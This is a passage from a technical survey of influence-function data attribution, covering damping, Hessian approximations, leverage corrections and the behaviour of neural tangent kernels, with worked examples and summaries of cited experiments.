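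Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also looked at which directions produced the improvement. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, they projected the solution onto directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, then above 0.01 and so on down to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the steep directions. It also kept rising after the steep directions had converged, as the solver made progress in the flatter ones. This is a problem for Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the largest eigenvalues, and for any method that stops early or needs heavy damping to converge. Flat directions are noisy, as Schioppa and colleagues said, but on these datasets they also contain much of the signal.

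### Choosing the damping

An accurate solver still needs a value for the damping $\lambda$. One could try several values and keep the one that best predicts retraining, but that takes hundreds of retrained models, and having those models reduces the need for an estimate. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter by varying the settings of several attribution methods on MNIST, a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and GPT-2. In one case, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient.

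More damping helps even though flat directions matter so much, likely in part because conjugate gradient ran for only ten steps by default. Heavier damping makes the system easier to solve, so some of the gain may come from the solver getting closer to the damped system's exact solution.

To choose $\lambda$ without retraining, Wang, Deng and colleagues calculate

$$\xi_\lambda=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,$$

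where $F$ is the empirical Fisher and $g$ is the gradient of the model's output on a test example. The ratio $\xi_\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is so large that the inverse treats all directions alike, and it is lower when small eigenvalues dominate. They choose the $\lambda$ for which its average over a set of test examples is closest to 0.5.

They tried the rule in six settings, from logistic regression to a music-generating transformer. Most settings used gradients projected down to 512 or 4,096 dimensions. The chosen damping gave a much better LDS than no damping, and in many cases it was close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently.

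The rule has only partial theoretical support. The ratio is one side of an inequality, and if the inequality holds, more damping is guaranteed to improve a version of the LDS. Computing the other side requires retrained models, so the rule replaces it with a threshold of 0.5, chosen because it worked in the experiments. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

They also found that influence scores from an early checkpoint sometimes had a higher LDS than scores from the fully trained model. This has no explanation so far. One would expect the opposite, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum.

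### Which approximations matter most

Even an exact solver only inverts the matrix it is given, and every matrix that is practical for a large network is an approximation of the Hessian. Hong measured how each simplification affects LDS on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks were small enough to compute the full Hessian, and Hong retrained about 5,000 models for each setting. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix gave the best LDS, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with layers treated separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

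For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the table shows how much each step contributed to the drop in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC.

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Treating layers as independent | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factorising each layer (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

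Early in training, most of the loss came from ignoring the network's own curvature. The curvature term shrinks as the model's remaining errors shrink, and by 1,000 epochs it hardly mattered. It would also be small throughout lazy training. The total differences between the methods shrank too, so a better matrix helps less for a model that has nearly converged.

This may not apply to larger models. Hong used no damping and discarded eigenvalues with absolute values below 0.0001 without testing other cut-offs, although Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that small eigenvalues can matter. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. However, they measured how often the top-ranked sentences contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, rather than how well the method predicted the outcome of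 retraining.

### Errors that an accurate solver leaves

Basu and colleagues ran the Iris experiment with both LiSSA and the exact inverse. LiSSA's correlations were only slightly lower, though the gap was larger for deeper networks. Even with the exact inverse, correlations fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay and from 0.82 to 0.56 in wider networks, so better solvers can't repair these errors. For networks without weight decay, they found that the formula predicted parameter changes of a very different size from those that retraining produced.

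Hong's results support this. Making the networks deeper lowered the LDS for every matrix, including the full Hessian, so depth makes the formula less accurate even when the curvature is exact. The gaps between the methods also widened, which means the curvature is harder to approximate in deeper networks.

Replacing the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, the standard repair for negative eigenvalues, can introduce its own error. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) computed influence with both matrices for one-hidden-layer networks on three tabular datasets. The solves were accurate to one part in 10,000, but the $R^2$ for the Gauss-Newton values was between $-0.19$ and $-0.49$, a worse fit than a constant would give. Since $R^2$ also penalises errors in magnitude, the ranking may have been better than these figures suggest.

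In ASTRA's results, averaging over random seeds helped more once the IHVP was accurate. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues think that without solver error, the main limit in some settings is the assumption that training has a single best solution. Averaging over several solutions reduces the error from this assumption, but an LDS of 0.6 still leaves much of the variation between retrained models unexplained.

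## What an exact inverse still misses when an example is removed

A better solver brings the computed inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) closer to its exact value. Zhang and Zhang used the exact inverse Hessian of their two-layer network, let the width go to infinity, and found that the influence function estimates still differed from the exact effect of removing an example from the kernel regression.

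This error comes from the influence formula, which extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its full removal. It is separate from solver instability, which Zhang and Zhang leave to future work. Their Hessian has no flat or downward-curving directions, because the ridge penalty keeps every eigenvalue at $\lambda$ or above.

### A shortfall equal to the leverage

In the infinite-width limit, the network is a linear model with features $\phi(x)$, and the Hessian of its summed squared loss and penalty is

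$$H_\lambda=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top+\lambda I.$$

The gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $\phi(x_i)$ times the error $f(x_i)-y_i$. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the example changes the output at $x$ by

$$\phi(x)^\top H_\lambda^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)=\alpha_i(x)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is again the sensitivity of the prediction at $x$ to the label $y_i$. The kernel removal formula gives the actual change in that prediction as $\alpha_i(x)\,(f_{-i}(x_i)-y_i)$.

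The only difference is the error at $x_i$. The influence function uses the error of a model that trained on example $i$, while the exact formula uses the error of a model that didn't. By Stone's result, the first error is $1-h_i$ times the second, so

$$\text{predicted change}=(1-h_i)\times\text{actual change},\qquad h_i=1-\lambda Q_{ii},$$

where $Q=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ as before. The expression for the leverage $h_i$ follows from $KQ=I-\lambda Q$.

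The prediction has the right sign but is too small, because the model was fitted to example $i$ and so has a smaller error on it than a model trained without it would. The same is true for the mean of four numbers, where each number has a leverage of $1/4$, so the formula gave three quarters of every actual change.

### Two training points

Suppose the kernel matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

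the labels are $1$ and $-1$, and the test point has kernel values 0.8 and 0.6 with the two training points. With $\lambda=1$, the prediction from both points is 0.133. Without the first point, it is $0.6\times(-1)/2=-0.3$, so the actual change is $-0.433$. The diagonal entries of $Q$ are 0.533, which gives a leverage of 0.467 and a predicted change of $0.533\times(-0.433)=-0.231$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Leverage | Actual change | Predicted change |
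|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.467 | −0.433 | −0.231 |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | −0.879 | −0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.987 | −0.986 | −0.013 |

As the penalty weakens, the actual effect of the removal grows and the predicted effect shrinks towards zero. With almost no penalty, the model fits both labels almost exactly. The loss gradient at the first point is then close to zero, so the influence function estimates almost no effect, although removing the point would change the model's prediction by nearly 1.

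Predicting the change in test loss adds another error. Write $\Delta$ for the actual change in the output. For squared loss, the influence is

$$I=\big(f(x_{\text{test}})-y_{\text{test}}\big)\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2,$$

and the influence function leaves out the squared term. If the test label is $1$ and $\lambda=1$, the actual influence of the first point is 0.469 and the estimate is 0.200. Correcting for leverage raises the estimate to 0.376, and the squared term supplies the remaining 0.094. In a large dataset one example rarely changes a prediction by much, so $\Delta^2$ is usually tiny. It is also easy to include, since anyone with a good estimate of the new output can compute the new loss directly.

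### What makes leverage high

The formula for the inverse of a block matrix gives another expression for leverage:

$$h_i=\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda},\qquad s_i=k(x_i,x_i)-k_{-i}(x_i)^\top(K_{-i}+\lambda I)^{-1}k_{-i}(x_i),$$

where $K_{-i}$ holds the kernel values among the other training examples and $k_{-i}(x_i)$ those between them and $x_i$. The quantity $s_i$ measures how much of the example's features the others fail to reproduce. It is close to zero for an image with many near-copies and close to $k(x_i,x_i)$ for one unlike anything else in the dataset.

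An influence function therefore underestimates, by a large factor, the effect of removing an example when the penalty is weak or the example is unusual. Zhang and Zhang prove a theorem about each condition.

### Weak regularisation

Let $\hat I$ be the influence function's estimate of the influence $I$ on the test loss. The error is

$$I-\hat I=h_iI+\frac{1-h_i}{2}\Delta^2.$$

For a helpful example, both terms are positive, so the estimate is too low by at least the fraction $h_i$. For a harmful example, $I$ is negative and the terms partly cancel.

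An example's leverage is a weighted average of $e/(e+\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $e$ of $K$, so it can't be lower than the value for the smallest eigenvalue, $e_{\min}$. From this, Zhang and Zhang derive a lower bound on the error:

$$|I-\hat I|\ \ge\ \frac{e_{\min}}{e_{\min}+\lambda}\,|I|-\frac12\Delta^2.$$

As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the fraction approaches 1, so the error, apart from the squared term, becomes about as large as the influence itself. They also show that the squared term is at most of order $1/(\lambda n^{3/2})$ with high probability, if the model generalises well and the test prediction doesn't depend too heavily on one example. For a fixed dataset, this guarantee also weakens as $\lambda$ falls.

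To test the bound, they varied $\lambda$ from $1/16$ to 16 on their two-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and measured the average error relative to the actual influence. They report that the bound reflected the measured error well in the kernel regime. They also repeated the comparison on their multi-class datasets.

The bound can still be very loose. In the two-point example with $\lambda=0.1$, the influence on the test loss is 0.972 and the estimate is 0.067, an error of 0.905, while the bound guarantees only 0.424. The bound also uses the smallest eigenvalue for every image, so a single pair of identical images makes that eigenvalue zero and the bound uninformative for the whole dataset.

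The expression with $s_i$ gives a limit in the other direction. For images of length one, $k(x_i,x_i)=1/2$ in Zhang and Zhang's kernel, so $s_i$ is at most $1/2$ and no leverage can exceed

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1/16$, this limit is 0.89, which allows severe underestimates. Zhang and Zhang's multi-class comparison with retraining used larger penalties, $\lambda=4$ on MNIST and $\lambda=10$ on CIFAR-10, which lower the limit to 0.11 and 0.05. An exact influence function for the same kernel regression would therefore have recovered at least 89% of every change in output on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Had they included it, it would probably have looked nearly as good as the kernel formula.

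Zhang and Zhang say their bound explains why weight decay improved the estimates in Basu and colleagues' experiments. This explanation fits the results for the small Iris network, where the predicted parameter changes had the wrong size without weight decay. The inverse was exact, so solver error wasn't the cause. The explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results less well, because three of the deeper networks had higher correlations without weight decay. Those were also rank correlations, which don't follow directly from a bound on the size of the error.

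### Unusual examples and the ranking

If every training example had the same leverage, the influence function would underestimate every change in output by the same factor. The ranking of examples would still be right, as it was for the invented Estimate A, but unequal leverages can change it.

If nine of ten training images are identical and the tenth is perpendicular to them, with $k(x_i,x_i)=1$ for every image, then the tenth has leverage $1/(1+\lambda)$ and each of the other nine has leverage $1/(9+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, these are 0.91 and 0.11.

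Suppose that removing the lone image would change a prediction by 0.5, and that removing a mislabelled image from the nine would change it by 0.1. The influence function predicts changes of 0.045 and 0.089, so it ranks the less influential image first. It underestimates the change most for isolated images, which are often the ones that someone looking for the cause of an error wants to find.

Zhang and Zhang's theorem about unusual examples assumes that the data come from several tight groups, where group $g$ contains a share $p_g$ of the $n$ training examples. For an example in that group, they prove that

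$$|I-\hat I|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{n^2p_g}}\;|I|+\frac12\Delta^2.$$

The square root is an upper bound on the example's leverage, which is the weight the regression puts on the example when reconstructing its features from the training set. The proof compares the regression's weights with those of a plain average over the $np_g$ members of the example's group. The average reproduces the features well with a small weight on each member. If the penalty is strong enough, the regression's weights are no larger overall, so the leverage must be small too. If one group has a hundredth as many examples as another, its bound is ten times as high.

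This upper bound guarantees small errors in dense regions but doesn't prove that errors in sparse regions are large. Part of the difficulty is also hidden in the constant $\gamma$, which limits how much of the total weight can fall on the example itself. An isolated example takes nearly all the weight, so $\gamma$ must then be about as large as $n$.

The theorem also requires a strong penalty. Even if every member of a group is within 0.001 of the group's centre, $\lambda$ must exceed about 7% of the largest eigenvalue of $K$, and that eigenvalue grows in proportion to $n$.

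The experiments suggest that the pattern holds beyond the cases the proof covers. Zhang and Zhang estimated the density of the data around each MNIST and CIFAR-10 training image and compared it with the relative error of the influence function. The error was lower for images in denser regions, whether $\lambda$ was large or small. They also checked the upper bound on simulated data with five groups for each label, each group twice as large as the one before.

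### Correcting for leverage in parameter space

If leverage explains the shortfall, one can divide the influence function's prediction by $1-h_i$ and keep working with the Hessian. For linear regression this correction is decades old. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten*, give it in the form

$$\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}=(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{y_i-\hat\theta^\top x_i}{1-h_i},$$

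where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. They also give the corresponding formula for the NTK of a wide two-layer network.

Their application depends on the size of the change. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant what salary would have earned approval. If other customers then have their data deleted, the lender must update the model, and the advice may no longer work. In their experiments, deleting as few as two training records invalidated up to 95% of the advice that popular methods produced. A formula that underestimates the effect of a deletion would make such advice seem more reliable than it is.

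The correction amounts to using the right Hessian. An influence function uses the curvature of all $n$ examples, including the one to be removed. A Newton step uses the curvature of the examples that remain:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx(H-H_i)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss and $H_i$ is example $i$'s contribution to it. For squared loss in a linear model, $H_i=\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, and

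$$(H-H_i)^{-1}\phi(x_i)=\frac{H^{-1}\phi(x_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

The Newton step is exact here because the loss is already quadratic.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this idea to other convex losses. They compute a Newton step for each example separately, and add the steps up to estimate the effect of removing a group. For logistic regression, each step is the ordinary influence function divided by $1-h_i$, with

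$$h_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability. This takes one extra product with $H^{-1}$ per example and no new inversions.

The correction was tested on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings. Each test trained a logistic regression on fixed features and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The corrected estimates closely matched the results of retraining in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the change. On 1,800 images of dogs and fish, each with 2,048 features, ordinary influence functions were accurate only under strong regularisation, while the corrected ones were accurate at every strength tested.

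Rubinstein and Hopkins also varied the number of training examples in a dataset of film reviews with 512 features. The two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered features and diverged as the dataset shrank, as expected, because the leverages add up to at most the number of parameters. Koh and Liang's logistic regression had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, so the average leverage was at most 0.14, which helps explain why their estimates matched retraining so well.

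In another experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled test images to a training set of trucks and cars. Ordinary influence functions underestimated how much removing such an image would change the model's prediction for that image, and the corrected estimates were much closer. A check for poisoned data based on the ordinary scores could miss an image that the corrected scores would reveal.

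For logistic regression, even a Newton step is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derive how quickly both errors shrink when the $d$ features are independent Gaussian variables and $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. For the removal of one random example, ignoring logarithmic factors, the typical errors in the parameters are of order

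$$\frac{d}{n^2}\ \text{ for the Newton step},\qquad \frac{d^{3/2}}{n^2}\ \text{ for the influence function}.$$

The influence function's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or roughly ten for 100 features. Large-scale work seldom uses Newton steps because each removed group needs its own inverse, while influence functions reuse a single one. For individual examples, the leverage correction avoids most of this extra computation, and Park and colleagues' derivation of TRAK includes that correction.

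So the leverage correction isn't an advantage of the kernel itself. The kernel formula that Zhang and Zhang tested includes the correction, but the Hessian formula they compared it with doesn't.

### Gauss-Newton and the empirical kernel

For squared loss, the connection goes further. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the network's output gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)^\top$, one per training example. With $p$ parameters, $J^\top J$ is a $p\times p$ matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian of the summed loss. The empirical tangent kernel on the training set is the $n\times n$ matrix $JJ^\top$. These two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and

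$$(J^\top J+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top=J^\top(JJ^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

To verify this, multiply both sides by $J^\top J+\lambda I$ on the left and by $JJ^\top+\lambda I$ on the right. Both sides become $J^\top JJ^\top+\lambda J^\top$. (If the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average over examples and not a sum, its damping has to be $\lambda/n$.)

The left-hand side appears in the damped Gauss-Newton influence function and the right-hand side in kernel ridge regression. The two methods give identical influence values if they use gradients at the same parameters, the same errors and the same $\lambda$. Zhang and Zhang use this identity to find the infinite-width limit of the classical formula.

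The kernel matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it is no better conditioned, and an iterative solver would still converge slowly in the directions with small eigenvalues. With a few thousand training examples, however, the kernel matrix can be inverted directly, without an iterative solver.

The kernel removal formula also gives useful values when a network fits its labels exactly, because it is computed from the labels. With squared loss, an exact fit makes every training gradient zero, so a damped influence function estimates zero influence for every example, even after division by $1-h_i$.

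The remaining differences come from the choice of kernel. The infinite-width NTK uses gradients at random initial weights, while the Gauss-Newton matrix normally uses gradients at the trained weights. If one method predicts retraining better, the advantage could come from the gradients, the leverage correction or the solver, and researchers need to test these separately to tell which.

### Solving for one number per training output

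*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) separates two of these factors by computing the same estimate in parameter space and in kernel space. The method applies to linearised networks with a ridge penalty and any loss convex in the outputs, including cross-entropy.

At the minimum of the training loss, the pull of the penalty towards the reference parameters exactly balances the loss gradients. In a linearised model, the loss gradients are combinations of the rows of $J$, so the distance the parameters have moved is such a combination too. This is true with or without the removed examples, and hence

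$$\hat\theta_{\text{after}}-\hat\theta_{\text{before}}=J^\top\Delta a,$$

where $\Delta a$ has one entry per training example and output. The unknown is now a vector whose length depends on the dataset and not on the number of parameters.

Part of that vector is already known. A removed example no longer contributes to the new parameters, so its coefficient must fall from a known value to zero. Sun and Valaee therefore solve only for the entries of the remaining examples, and the system gets smaller as more data is removed.

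Both of their versions use the Hessian of the remaining data, so they take Newton steps and already account for leverage. With squared loss and no solver error, both would be exact on the linearised model.

They compared the two versions on a linearised fully connected network and 2,000 MNIST images, and on a linearised convolutional network and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars. They removed between 10% and 90% of the images from the whole MNIST set, or from the planes alone. Both versions gave parameters close to those of the retrained model and similar accuracy on the removed images. The kernel version was generally faster.

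The size of the problem explains the difference in speed. The fully connected network has about 2.9 million parameters, while the kernel matrix for 2,000 images with ten outputs each has 20,000 rows. Sun and Valaee also assume that the kernel matrix has already been computed, which is reasonable when many removals are planned but less so for a single one. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten classes, the empirical kernel matrix would have 500,000 rows and take up about two terabytes at double precision.

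The kernel version can also handle infinitely wide networks, which have no list of parameters. Sun and Valaee removed half the training data from two such models, one fully connected and one convolutional, and compared the estimated changes at ten test images with the changes from refitting. The estimates were accurate for both models, including the fully connected one with cross-entropy loss, for which Zhang and Zhang's exact formula isn't available.

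The penalty also makes a large difference to the estimates for an ordinary network. Sun and Valaee trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, and its linearised version, to tell 3s from 8s. A stronger penalty kept the two networks closer together but lowered test accuracy. When they removed images from the ordinary network's training set, the parameter and kernel versions both matched retraining well under a strong penalty but were unreliable under a weak one.

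The leverage correction matters most when the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty also lets the network move away from the linearised model in which the correction is exact. Zhang and Zhang's case for the kernel is therefore harder to apply to real networks.

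## Whether trained networks behave like their tangent kernels

The removal formula for kernel regression keeps the kernel fixed, so when the trained network has learned features, the formula computes influence in a different model. That kernel model may make different predictions from the network, and even if their predictions match, the two may respond differently when an example is removed.

### Matching the predictions but missing the influence

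Suppose that a trained network predicts exactly like kernel regression with its own final kernel. Write $F(\Theta,D)$ for the prediction at some test input from kernel $\Theta$ and dataset $D$, and $\Theta_D$ for the kernel that the network ends up with after training on $D$. Removing example $i$ then changes the prediction by

$$\big[F(\Theta_D,D_{-i})-F(\Theta_D,D)\big]+\big[F(\Theta_{D_{-i}},D_{-i})-F(\Theta_D,D_{-i})\big].$$

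The removal formula gives the first bracket exactly. It leaves out the second, which is the example's effect through the kernel.

In a very small network, the omitted part can be the whole effect. Take

$$f(x)=u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2,$$

with all four weights starting at 0.01 and no penalty. Its tangent kernel is $(u_1^2+v_1^2)x_1x_1'+(u_2^2+v_2^2)x_2x_2'$. Train it with very small steps on two examples, $x=(1,2)$ and $x=(1,0)$, both with label 2. The table shows what happens to the prediction at the test input $(0,1)$ after removing the second example.

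| Method | Prediction from both examples | Prediction without the second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | 0 | 0.995 | +0.995 |
| Kernel at initialisation | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Kernel after training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both examples, the only exact fit puts all the weight on $x_1$, so $u_2$ and $v_2$ shrink to zero. The final kernel then does not depend on $x_2$, so it cannot be used to show that the network would have relied on $x_2$ without the second example. The initial kernel does better but still underestimates the change by a fifth, because it divides the weight between the two inputs. In the network, the larger weights grow faster and leave almost no weight on $x_1$.

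The trained kernel reproduces the network's original prediction perfectly but wrongly gives an influence of zero. A damped Gauss-Newton influence function also gives zero because it uses the same gradients at the final weights.

### Choosing the kernel

Estimating influence with the infinite-width kernel assumes that training is lazy and that the network is so wide that its random initial weights don't matter.

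The empirical kernel at initialisation doesn't require a very wide network, because it is computed from the actual network's gradients. But using it still assumes lazy training. If the initial weights are random, this kernel contains nothing learned from data. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, so the initial kernel already includes the features from pretraining.

The empirical kernel after training reflects the features the network learned from the whole dataset, so it can be useful even if the kernel changed a lot early in training. But it can predict the result of retraining without an example only if that retraining would leave the kernel nearly unchanged, and if the trained network's outputs are close to those of a regression on its final gradients.

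Movement of the kernel doesn't by itself mean that a network has learned anything useful. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2024 paper, therefore gives two definitions of feature learning. The weaker one requires only a noticeable change in the empirical kernel. The stricter one requires the kernel to become better aligned with the labels, as measured by

$$A=\frac{y^\top Ky}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

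Some researchers also use "features" to mean hidden-layer activations. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that these activations can change during lazy training, and supports this with a small ReLU network trained on text. For kernel influence, the features that must stay fixed are the gradients.

### Kernel change during training

Image classifiers trained from random weights usually violate this condition early on. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and the similar dataset CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as

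$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(KK'^\top)}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert},$$

which is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and then kept changing at a slower, steady rate. The same happened when they kept the learning rate constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the slowdown. They found similar results for other residual networks and a simple convolutional network.

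To measure how much the change mattered, they trained a network normally for varying numbers of epochs, then linearised it at that point and trained only the linearised model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training.

This is strong evidence against using the initial kernel for such networks. It is more favourable to a kernel from later in training, but two models with equal error rates can still make different predictions or depend on different training images.

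The theory assumes very small steps, so Fort and colleagues also tested whether a smaller learning rate would close the gap between the ordinary network and its linearisation. The ordinary network still performed better during the first few epochs.

In another experiment they copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. The earlier they made the copies, the more the final kernels differed. So the kernel after training depends on the order of the data as well as the data, and the kernel from one run may not suit another. Leaving an example out from the start of training could also alter this early phase, but they didn't test that.

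### Kernel models of trained networks

A kernel from a trained network can predict that network's outputs fairly well. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, took the final gradients of several classifiers and used them to build kernel models. For a classifier with $C$ outputs, their main kernel adds up the gradient products over all outputs and scales the result:

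$$k(x,x')=\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C}g_c(x)^\top g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g_c(x)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g_c(x')\rVert^2}},$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of output $c$. The scaling gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself. They then fitted a linear classifier on the kernel values, using the same training data as the network.

To compare the two models, they computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the probabilities that the models assigned to the correct class of each test input. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

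| Network and data | Kendall's $\tau$ | Kernel accuracy minus network accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two-class MNIST | 0.708 | +0.03 |
| Convolutional, two-class MNIST | 0.857 | −0.2 |
| Convolutional, two-class CIFAR-10 | 0.711 | −2.1 |
| Convolutional, two-class Fashion-MNIST | 0.882 | −2.2 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.776 | −0.28 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | −0.29 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.700 | −0.4 |
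| BERT-base, CoLA | 0.78 | −0.1 |

BERT-base is a pretrained transformer, and CoLA is a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Ignoring ties, the lowest value, 0.70, means that the two models put 85% of pairs in the same order, and the highest means that they do so for 94%. The surrogates are therefore good approximations, but they may still make many errors on individual inputs.

Most of the differences between kernels don't show up in accuracy. For ResNet18, Engel and colleagues compared six kernels whose accuracy was always within about half a point of the network's, but whose $\tau$ ranged from 0.41 to 0.78. Removing the scaling from the main kernel lowered $\tau$ to 0.66 for ResNet18 and from 0.81 to about 0.5 for BERT-base. So a result for one version of the empirical kernel doesn't necessarily apply to another.

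The match was worse when the training data contained an attack. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as a single target class. The main kernel's $\tau$ was 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on test images with the square. They then flagged a test image if at least three of the five training images most similar to it under the same kernel were poisoned. This found all the poisoned test images with almost no false alarms. A kernel can therefore be useful for finding related training data even if it doesn't closely reproduce the network's outputs.

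None of these experiments measured the effect of removing training data. Engel and colleagues define an example's attribution as its kernel value multiplied by its fitted weight, plus an equal share of a constant. These attributions add up to the surrogate's output, but they don't predict how the network's output would change if it were retrained without the example. Even a surrogate that matched the network's outputs perfectly might not predict that change, as the four-weight network shows.

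### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

A pretrained network may need only a small adjustment to learn a new task, so the kernel at its starting weights could remain accurate. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, formalized this idea in a theorem that assumes a suitable prompt makes the new task a special case of the pretraining task. For example, a prompt for classifying film reviews might add "It was" and a blank, so that the model only has to choose between "great" and "terrible".

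If pretrained models solve the prompted task better and better as they get wider, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output approaches zero before fine-tuning begins, leaving little for fine-tuning to correct. Malladi and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions on the architecture, the model's changes become linear in its parameters and its gradients stay nearly fixed as the width grows, which they call kernel behaviour.

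They tested it on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a pretrained transformer, using 16 or 64 examples per class. The table shows average accuracy on some of these tasks, with 64 examples per class and ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel at pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR, film reviews | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| AG News, news topics | 86.8 | 85.6 |
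| QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC, question types | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues also directly measured the linearity of the changes and the stability of the kernel, and concluded that 8 of the 14 tasks consistently led to kernel behaviour. Their thresholds, which they chose by hand, were generous. A linearised model passed if it achieved half the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel passed if its average relative change was below 2, so a kernel whose every entry doubled would pass. They advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

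The paper attributes the failures to some prompts not resembling the pretraining task. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gives the model little indication that it should classify a question. On tasks where the kernel came within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, removing the prompt widened the gap to as much as 16 points.

The right kernel also depends on the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues show that the corresponding kernel is

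$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\big).$$

This kernel isn't symmetric, so the usual kernel regression formulas don't carry over directly. The paper also cites a result that no kernel can describe the later stages of Adam training with large batches.

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) has since used the pretrained kernel for attribution. It replaces fine-tuning with regression on this kernel, so it can score training examples without repeated fine-tuning. It justifies the replacement on the grounds that the regression performs about as well as fine-tuning. As with the surrogates above, similar performance is only indirect evidence about influence.

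Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the kernel in larger models. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On a financial sentiment task, the kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99.

A change in the kernel's size alone is fairly harmless. If the kernel doubles, unpenalised training follows the same path twice as fast. With a ridge penalty, doubling the kernel has the same effect on the fitted predictions as halving $\lambda$. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that training with a kernel nearly proportional to the initial one is equivalent to training with the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus an error term. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the bound on that error is about 14%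 of the main term's largest possible value.

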